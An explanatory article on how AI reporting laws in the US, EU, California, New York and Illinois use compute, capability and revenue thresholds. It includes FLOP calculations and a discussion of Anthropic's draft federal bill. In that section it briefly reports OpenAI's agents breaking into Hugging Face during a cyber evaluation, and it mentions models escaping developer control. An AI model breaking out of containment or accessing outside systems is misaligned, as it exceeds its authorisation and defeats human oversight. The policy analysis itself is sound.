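# How AI reporting rules define compute and capability thresholds

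## What a threshold does in an AI reporting rule

An AI reporting rule is a law or government order that requires companies developing artificial intelligence to publish information about their models or give it to a public authority. The information can be a short description of a new model, the results of safety tests, a plan for managing dangerous capabilities or a notice that something has gone wrong. The United States issued the first such rule with a computation threshold in October 2023, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. Each rule covers only a small number of models or companies, so it needs a test, based on some fact about the model or its developer, to determine whether the duties apply. The test is usually the amount of computation used to train the model, with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations.

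A rule that covered every model would produce more reports than anyone could use. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, but more than 200 had by about the start of 2025. Each extra report takes a developer time to write and an official time to read and understand. California's legislators were mainly concerned about the burden on developers. Their findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the state's statute, include the aim of tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislators also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need another law.

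A company also has to be able to tell from the test whether the rule covers it. The G7 countries addressed their October 2023 code of conduct to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems". Such imprecise wording would be a problem in a law with fines, but the code is voluntary. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. Under the statute, it should consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated it is to determine this, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

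### From a planned training run to a penalty

Suppose a company plans to train a large language model on 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for forty days. To find out whether the California law will apply, it has to estimate how many operations the training run will take.

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The American state laws also count integer operations. A FLOP figure is a total number of operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of one Nvidia A100, an older chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week.

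In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, a March 2024 note, assumed that an H100 reaches 40 per cent of its top speed at low numerical precision, or 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second. On that assumption, the company's 50,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Forty days is 3.456 million seconds, so the run takes about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company ran the same machines at the same speed for only twenty-five days, the total would be about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, under the 10^26 line. Lawyers also have to distinguish total FLOP from FLOP per second because the 2023 US order contained a separate reporting duty for computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever their owners used them for.

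The company now compares its 1.4 × 10^26 operations with the threshold in California's statute. The statute defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Other rules count the stages of training differently. The company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training with the intention of using that much compute, but a plan to train is not enough. If it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations.

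California does not require a company to notify anyone merely because it crosses the compute threshold. Every frontier developer's first public duty comes at release, when it must publish a transparency report that includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and publish a general framework for managing such risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control of the model that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The transparency report does not have to state the model's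 compute total, so readers cannot use it to check the company's own calculation of whether it is covered.

Other rules require developers to notify the authorities earlier. Heim and Koessler describe the 2023 US order as requiring companies to notify the government of ongoing and planned work on models above the threshold. The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission that its model has met the Act's test. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will soon bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file that names the company, its owners and its contacts. The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a similar bar, starting in January 2027.

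If the company ignores these requirements, California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A company with the same training run but revenue of $200 million would still have to produce the basic transparency report and the incident reports, but it would face no civil penalty under that clause for omitting them. New York and Illinois cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

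### Why more computation has meant more capable models

Training finds useful values for a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a language model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This is repeated across an enormous body of text. More parameters let the model capture finer patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn from. Both require more arithmetic, and the total amount of arithmetic is the training compute.

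Researchers have found that a model's error on new text, called loss, falls fairly smoothly and predictably as training compute grows, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. These patterns are called scaling laws. Lower loss has usually come with better performance on practical tasks, though less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication before performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute jumps like this to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer, but a counterargument is that for many tasks only the right answer is useful.

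A regulator who counts operations is using them as a proxy for risk, which is hard to measure directly. Compute is an imperfect indicator of capability, which is itself an imperfect indicator of risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". They would use it as a first filter to bring models to a regulator's attention, and base most decisions about safeguards on closer tests. The evidence on how well the proxy works has shifted as developers have changed their methods.

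### Three families of measure

Compute measures what goes into a model, and the most similar measure is training cost. The California legislature combined the two in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, calculated from average market prices for cloud computing. Input thresholds can also vary by subject. In the 2023 US order, President Biden set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, because a small specialised model may pose dangers that a small chatbot does not.

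A regulator can instead base a threshold on what a model can do. It can measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and with wider evaluations, in which testers probe for a particular ability such as breaking into computer systems. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), takes this approach. Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies had 60 days to do this, a deadline that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts at 1 August 2026. Developers participate voluntarily, and the order expressly creates no licensing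 requirement. A developer outside the classified process would have trouble working out whether its model qualifies, so the voluntary framework is meant to let developers ask the government while a model is still under development.

The remaining family of thresholds measures the company, usually by annual revenue, as in the $500 million tests in the three state laws. Some proposals would use research spending. New York moved to this family from another while settling its law. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the text the governor signed in December 2025 identified covered developers by their spending on compute, but legislators had already agreed to substitute the revenue test. A count of users, which Heim and Koessler also discuss, doesn't fit neatly into any of these families because it measures how widely a model has spread.

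The families of thresholds differ in when they can be measured. A developer can estimate compute from its training plan, before it has spent anything, and its revenue for the previous year is already in its accounts. Capability can be measured only once there is a model to test, and the number of users only after release. Heim and Koessler argue that a first filter must be easy to measure early in a model's life. For now, that rules out capability tests as the first filter, whatever advantages they have later. Their argument still allows a rule to start with compute and move on to evaluations.

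### What the numbers amount to

10^26 is ten times 10^25, a gap that is easier to grasp in money. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worked out what each would have cost in March 2024:

| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours, at 40% of top speed | 3.47 million | 34.7 million |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $6.94 million | $69.4 million |
| Cost with half as much again for faults and failed runs | $10.4 million | $104 million |

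Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $119 million on the older A100 chips, at $0.80 an hour and 60 per cent of top speed, before any allowance for faults. These figures cover only computing time, not salaries or data, and chips and rental prices have changed since. They show how expensive each threshold was to reach when governments were setting it. Clark thought that very few companies had probably spent $100 million on a single run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies and systems than it had expected.

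*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 405B each used at least 10^25 FLOP. It equates 10^26 FLOP with roughly five times the compute for GPT-4, which places GPT-4 near 2 × 10^25. No known model exceeded 10^26 FLOP at the time of writing.

Those estimates date from around the start of 2025 and are no guide to the models of 2026. Heim and Koessler report that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a leading run would go from GPT-4's level past 10^26 in about fourteen months, and past 10^27 in under three years. This is a loose extrapolation, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and nearly two years later the article still reported no known model above 10^26. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026, whose parameters are not public, have not published training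 compute figures that would show whether their models have passed these levels.

### The main rules by date

- **30 October 2023, United States:** President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties above 10^26 operations; President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- **13 June 2024, European Union:** The European Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act, under which general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk.
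- **29 September 2025, California:** Governor Newsom signed SB 53, with effect from 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) records.
- **19 December 2025, New York:** Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act and, on 27 March 2026, its amended form; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
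- **2 June 2026, United States:** President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with a classified cyber benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.
- **6 July 2026, Illinois:** Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; the date of signing is that in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, while Latham & Watkins give 7 July.

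## Broad definitions for analysis and narrow definitions for enforcement

Governments ask AI developers for information mainly for aggregate analysis and enforcement. Aggregate analysis covers industry-wide trends, such as how many large models companies train in a year, how fast training compute is growing, or what share of developers test their models for hacking ability. In enforcement, an authority holds a particular company to a duty and can fine it or stop it from releasing a model if it falls short. Analysts usually want a broad definition that includes most of the activity, while enforcement works better with a narrow definition that covers a few cases precisely. A legislature that writes only one threshold has to compromise between the two.

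### What analysis and enforcement require

Totals are too low if a definition leaves out much of the activity. If developers had to report only models above 10^26 operations, an authority could add up the compute in the filings, but the sum would omit every smaller model, and the authority couldn't tell from the filings how much was missing. A fixed threshold can also distort trends. Some of the rise since 2017 in the number of models above 10^23 operations came from developers who were already active and started training larger models, so the rise overstates growth in the total number of models.

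Analysts also need the definition to stay the same from year to year. If an authority raises its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, the number of reports drops even though companies are training as much as before. The authority can collect reports under both definitions for a year or two so that analysts can measure how much of the drop comes from the change. Filings also have to be easy to complete, because a broad definition covers many small companies. Analysts can estimate an industry's growth from training compute reported to the nearest power of ten, although such figures would be too imprecise for deciding whether a company had crossed a legal threshold.

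Errors matter more in enforcement than in analysis, because wrongly fining one company isn't offset by failing to fine another. A company has to know in advance that the duty applies to it, and the authority has to be able to prove the facts that trigger the duty, preferably from records that exist anyway, such as chip-hours and invoices. The definition should also cover few companies whose models pose no serious danger, particularly if the penalties are heavy.

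Analysis and enforcement can interfere with each other when they rely on the same filing. A company that expects officials to use its figures against it has a reason to report the lowest number it can defend, or to stop training just below the threshold, and either makes the statistics worse. But a survey with no penalty for ignoring it will miss the companies that would rather not answer, so even purely statistical data collection needs some enforcement, if only of the duty to file.

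### A worked example with invented numbers

A threshold is a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into two groups and can get a case wrong in either direction. Consider a hypothetical country with 200 models, 10 of them dangerous. A low compute threshold covers 60 models, including all 10 dangerous ones, while a high threshold covers 12 models, including 7 of the dangerous ones.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
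|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 60 | 12 |
| Share of dangerous models caught | 10 of 10 (100%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Share of covered models that are dangerous | 10 of 60 (17%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Harmless models covered | 50 | 5 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0 | 3 |

Neither threshold is better on both shares. To choose between them, the legislature has to assign a cost *f* to each filing, including the official's time to read it, and a cost *m* to each dangerous model missed. The low threshold costs 60*f*, and the high threshold costs 12*f* + 3*m*. The low threshold therefore costs less when 60*f* < 12*f* + 3*m*, or *m* > 16*f*.

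Three of the 48 models between the two thresholds are dangerous. If the legislature lowers the threshold, it therefore requires 16 extra filings for each extra dangerous model it finds.

Now suppose that a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage, but that receiving a filing gives the authority only a 1 per cent chance of preventing it. A miss then costs $10 million on average. If a filing is a short form that costs $20,000, the break-even point is $320,000 and the low threshold is clearly better. If it is a full safety assessment with outside testing that costs $2 million, the break-even point is $32 million and the high threshold is better. The better threshold therefore depends on how burdensome the duty is, even when the models and their dangers are the same.

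Mistakes cost more again when the authority can block models. Let *w* be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless model, and assume for simplicity that the authority blocks every model above the threshold. The low threshold leads to 50 wrongful blocks, and the high one leads to 5 wrongful blocks and 3 misses, so the low threshold is worthwhile only if the cost of a miss, *m*, is more than 15*w*. If a wrongful block costs $100 million, a miss would have to cost more than $1.5 billion to justify the low threshold.

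A legislature could also use both lines. It could require the $20,000 form from all 60 developers (assuming one model each), for $1.2 million in total, and the $2 million assessment only from the 12 above the high line, for $24 million. If officials could use the forms to identify the other three dangerous models and require assessments of those too, the total would be $31.2 million, compared with $120 million for assessing all 60. To make this possible, the form would have to cover more than compute, because officials could not use a compute figure alone to tell those three models from the 45 harmless ones around them.

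Real regulators couldn't fill in the table, because nobody knows which models are the dangerous ones. The example also treats every miss as equally bad, when one very dangerous model might matter more than the other nine together. It still shows that whether a threshold is right depends on what happens to those who cross it.

### The 2023 order and the Commerce Department's proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule that would have required companies to report regularly under the order. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, companies would have reported their current and planned work on the models, the results of red-teaming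 (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives.

The proposal kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough connections between the machines. At a top speed of 10^20, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed. Reports on clusters would therefore have let the bureau know which companies could carry out a very large training run, even if they had not started one. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of any run or cluster over the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and answered its follow-up questions within thirty days. The bureau expected no more than fifteen companies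 to exceed the thresholds.

A definition that covers only fifteen filers is very narrow, yet the bureau justified collecting the information largely on the grounds that it was needed for analysis. It said the government had to know how companies were developing these models to judge whether the defence industry could rely on them. A nearly complete list of the largest developers might well have answered that question, but it would have been much less useful for finding out how far behind the next fifty companies were, or whether small developers were reaching the same abilities with less compute.

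In January 2024 the same department used a looser definition when it proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers and report certain training runs. The proposed rule concerned large models that someone could use for malicious cyber activity. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, its technical criteria "may include" a compute figure, which the department left open. The loose definition made sense for gathering intelligence on foreign customers, but a cloud company could not have worked out its duties until the department set the number.

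The department had not issued a final reporting rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the quarterly series never began. A second Trump order required agencies to review everything they had done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which went to press soon afterwards, called the fate of the proposed rules uncertain. Relying on an executive order is a serious weakness for a statistical series, because the series has to run for years to be valuable and a new president can revoke the order.

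### The European floor at 10^23

The EU's AI Act imposes basic duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, including those below the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk. The Act describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but gives no numerical threshold. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines added an indicative test, which treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure because it is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

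The 10^23 FLOP figure is a guide, and the legal test is still whether a model is general enough. Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech would fall outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, while a sufficiently general model below 10^23 can fall inside it. A company whose model is near 10^23 FLOP therefore has less certainty about whether the definition applies than it would under a fixed threshold, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

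The floor is a hundredth of the 10^25 line, and the duties there are lighter. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties. Above the upper line, the Act also requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. This split between lighter and heavier duties matches the invented example quite well.

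However, the EU did not create its lower tier mainly to produce statistics. Providers keep the technical documentation and hand it over when the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks for it. The Commission could build a series by asking every provider for the same compute figures each year, but the Act doesn't require providers to submit them routinely. Providers in the lower tier can also be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the imprecision of the floor is a bigger problem than it would be in a survey.

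### How the United States counts greenhouse gases

Environmental regulators have long separated national emissions totals from reports by individual companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has compiled a national inventory of greenhouse gas emissions since the 1990s. It covers the whole economy, including cars, farms and forests, without requiring a report from every source. The agency mostly estimates emissions by multiplying a measure of activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by the average emissions per unit of that activity.

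Besides the inventory, the EPA runs the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which collects annual figures from around 8,000 large facilities and fuel suppliers. In most industries, a facility must report if it emits at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, in a year. When the EPA set up the programme in 2009, it compared thresholds from 1,000 to 100,000 tonnes and found that going below 25,000 would add many reporters but few emissions. The agency estimates that the programme covers 85 to 90 per cent of national emissions, because fuel suppliers' reports include emissions from the fuel their customers burn.

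A facility that drops below the cut-off must keep reporting until it has stayed under 25,000 tonnes for five years in a row, or under 15,000 for three. AI rules could borrow this. A developer that trained one model above the threshold and then a smaller one would continue to file for a few years, so the authority could see whether it had really scaled back or had found a way to reach the same abilities with less compute.

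The comparison is weaker in other ways. The EPA's cut-off measures the quantity that causes the harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a small plant warms the climate as much as a tonne from a large one, so a programme that covers 85 per cent of emissions covers 85 per cent of the problem. Compute is only a proxy for danger, so filings that covered 85 per cent of all training compute might still leave out the most dangerous small model. The inventory also depends on good fuel statistics and well-understood chemistry. Analysts can estimate total training compute from chip sales or electricity use, but they have to guess how much of the computing went into training rather than running finished models for users.

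Both halves of the American system are in trouble. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end the reporting programme for most types of facility and to suspend it for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034. It also missed the April 2025 deadline for sending the inventory to the United Nations, and the public got the inventory only after the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, requested it under freedom of information law. Having two systems gives some protection, because the EPA can still estimate a national total without the facility reports. But that total would be less accurate, because the agency uses the reports to improve its estimates for several industries.

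### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill combines broad reporting duties with a very narrow power to block a model. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and tell the Commerce Department about major safety incidents. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Anthropic's earlier proposals would have applied such duties only to very large developers, so the duties are broad mainly in what they require.

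The government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the department would need an order from a federal judge in the District of Columbia, and that no other agency could suspend the model.

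Anthropic took the figures from California law, according to a statement by Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, that appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. California's SB 53 uses the same $1 billion and 50 people to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess and write about. A developer that wrongly decides a risk is large enough to count under SB 53 writes some unnecessary pages. In Anthropic's draft, the figures determine whether a court can stop a model, so mistakes in either direction do far more harm.

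Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the test excludes harms such as AI-powered fraud. This is right about blocking a model but too strong about regulation in general, because the reporting duties would still apply, and Cimino says the threshold doesn't relieve companies of liability or restrict the government's other tools. Even so, under the bill the federal government couldn't suspend a model likely to kill 40 people, because no other agency could do it.

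In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The blogger thezvi argues that the break-in would not have triggered anything because it caused neither $1 billion in damage nor 50 deaths. I think this argument merges two tests that the draft keeps separate.

Cimino says developers would have to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which seems to describe the Hugging Face break-in. The blocking test also concerns the risk of harm, so a break-in that did little damage could still be evidence of worse harm to come, though it is much less clear whether a judge would call that risk imminent.

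The procedure for blocking a model narrows the test further. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would have to make its own detailed case, and that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that, under the draft, it would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Hashim also criticises the lack of licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. This could weaken reporting too, because developers could choose whichever evaluator asked the fewest questions, leaving the department with poor information.

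There is a reasonable argument for a high bar. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose comments appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the bill is weaker than its main rival in Congress. But he says that someone who took safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. This worry is practical for Anthropic because, CNA reports, Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. In the invented example's terms, Anthropic puts a high value on *w*, the cost of a wrongful block, and its critics put a much higher value on *m*.

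A high bar for harm doesn't give a company much certainty, though. A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, but it can't calculate whether a judge will find an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) listed some grounds for action that are easier to prove. An agency could seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models, if a developer had not published a required report, or if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. A court can check most of these facts from documents, without predicting how many people might die.

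Anthropic has since made some concessions. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told lawmakers it would rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws. Cimino said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". On 30 November the company's chief executive published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five principles include testing and auditing. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) says the outline would give the government authority to block models that testing shows to be unsafe.

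### One definition or two

The best argument for a single definition is that everyone knows which rules apply to them. A company does one calculation, officials keep one list, and nobody goes to court over which tier a model belongs in. The figures may also be more reliable if penalties back them. The FRONTIER Act, the rival House bill, uses a single threshold and applies only to developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

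The Commerce proposal suggests that a single threshold can work when there are few potential filers, the duties are moderate, and the question is mostly about the largest developers. A second definition would have added little to that proposal. A single threshold works less well when a legislature also wants information about the rest of the industry, or wants to attach a power as drastic as blocking. If officials raised the threshold to spare small companies, they would lose their data on those companies.

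This loss would be greater if a federal law also stopped states from collecting the information. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive. Under that version, a state could add a broader reporting duty alongside a narrow federal one.

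With two definitions, a legislature can set each boundary according to how burdensome the duty is, as the EU has roughly done. But this also creates two boundaries to dispute, and the EU's lower one is vague. The vagueness matters less if crossing that boundary only requires filing a short form, so a legislature that wants a broad tier for analysis should keep that tier's fines small and limit them to failing to file or filing false figures.

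The tiers also have to connect. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department receives information within 72 hours but then has to prove the danger from scratch in court. A better link would let a worrying report trigger a compulsory test of that model. A test would do much less harm than a wrongful block, and its results would give a judge firmer evidence than a forecast. One law could contain all of this, with a short annual return from every developer above 10^23 operations, and safety assessments for developers above a higher threshold or whose returns raised concern. Developers just under the higher threshold would have a reason to understate their compute, so the authority would need the power to check some returns against records of chip use.

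## Counting the operations used in training

The compute figure a developer reports is an estimate, which can be calculated from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method, while California's statute doesn't specify one. Deciding which work to include is harder than doing either calculation, because developers also use their chips to create training data, run experiments and run the model on practice tasks.

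### Counting from the model and its data

For most large language models, a good approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. If the developer uses the same text several times, every pass adds to *D*. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer made 164 passes through 61 billion tokens, so *D* was about 10 trillion.

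Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under California's threshold of 10^26.

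The 6 is the number of operations for one parameter and one token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction by multiplying the parameter by an incoming number and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to reduce the error, which takes four. It uses one multiplication and one addition to find how the error depends on the parameter, and another of each to carry the error back to earlier layers.

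Developers sometimes freeze some of a model's parameters so that training doesn't change them. Each frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, according to *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation, which halves the total. *Estimation*, the method behind the research organisation Epoch AI's public database of models, converts these figures by counting each pair as two operations, as chipmakers usually do when they state speed.

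The formula leaves out most of the operations used in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The omitted operations equal roughly *n* / 12*w* of the formula's total, where *n* is the number of tokens the model handles at once and *w* is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. For a model with a width of 16,000, they add about 4 per cent for texts of 8,000 tokens and about 67 per cent for texts of 128,000 tokens. The Commission's footnote on when to ignore these operations compares the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width, so practically any language model meets its condition. A developer that trains mostly on long documents would get a more accurate total by counting the operations in each pass directly, which the Commission also allows.

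Mixture-of-experts models need a different adjustment because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *P* therefore has to be the number of parameters active for each token. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 operations. If the developer used all 1 trillion parameters in the formula, it would get 9 × 10^25, which is twenty times as much and far above the EU threshold. The Commission defines *P* as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

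### Counting from chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

The number of operations is *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*, where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they ran in seconds, *H* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* is the average share of that peak they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent of peak for 90 days (7.776 million seconds), perform 10^4 × (7.776 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

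*N* and *L* are in the developer's records, and the chipmaker publishes *H*. *U* is usually the least certain. In the example, a *U* of 35 per cent would give 2.7 × 10^25 operations, and 45 per cent would give 3.5 × 10^25.

The value of *U* also depends on whether it includes recalculated operations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them in the backward pass. If they recalculate everything, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The Commission lets developers leave out this extra work, so a developer that took *U* straight from its chips' activity counters could overstate its total by up to a third.

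Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They recommend that regulators ask for both estimates and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product). When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is within a factor of about 1.2 of each.

The Commission asks for only one estimate, which must be, in the developer's best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30%" of the reported figure. A developer can therefore report 8.0 × 10^24 if it believes the true total is between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The top of that range is over the EU threshold, but the notification duty depends on the estimate, so the developer would normally only have to keep monitoring its compute. The true total could also be over the threshold for any other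 estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25.

A developer whose estimate exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, often before training starts, and give the estimate to two significant figures with a description of its method. California's statute contains no margin of error.

### Which work belongs in the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the EU uses a broad, cumulative count. Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory introduction, covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. The European Commission tells developers to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", with listed exceptions. For models without systemic risk, including those near the 10^23 floor, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A developer may therefore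 have to count compute used to generate training data at the upper threshold but leave it out at the lower one.

California's wording is shorter. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the total includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The statute has no list of exceptions. Neither law counts the operations a finished model uses to answer users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same gap in the revoked US order.

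Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, counts in both the EU and California. The EU recital lists "fine-tuning", and California's statute includes "any subsequent fine-tuning". Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the 2023 US order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. In the EU, the count also continues after release, even though the recital refers to work "prior to deployment". The Commission treats later versions from the same developer as the same model and expects the developer to monitor compute throughout the model's life. A model released at 9 × 10^24 operations would cross the threshold once its updates had used more than 10^24.

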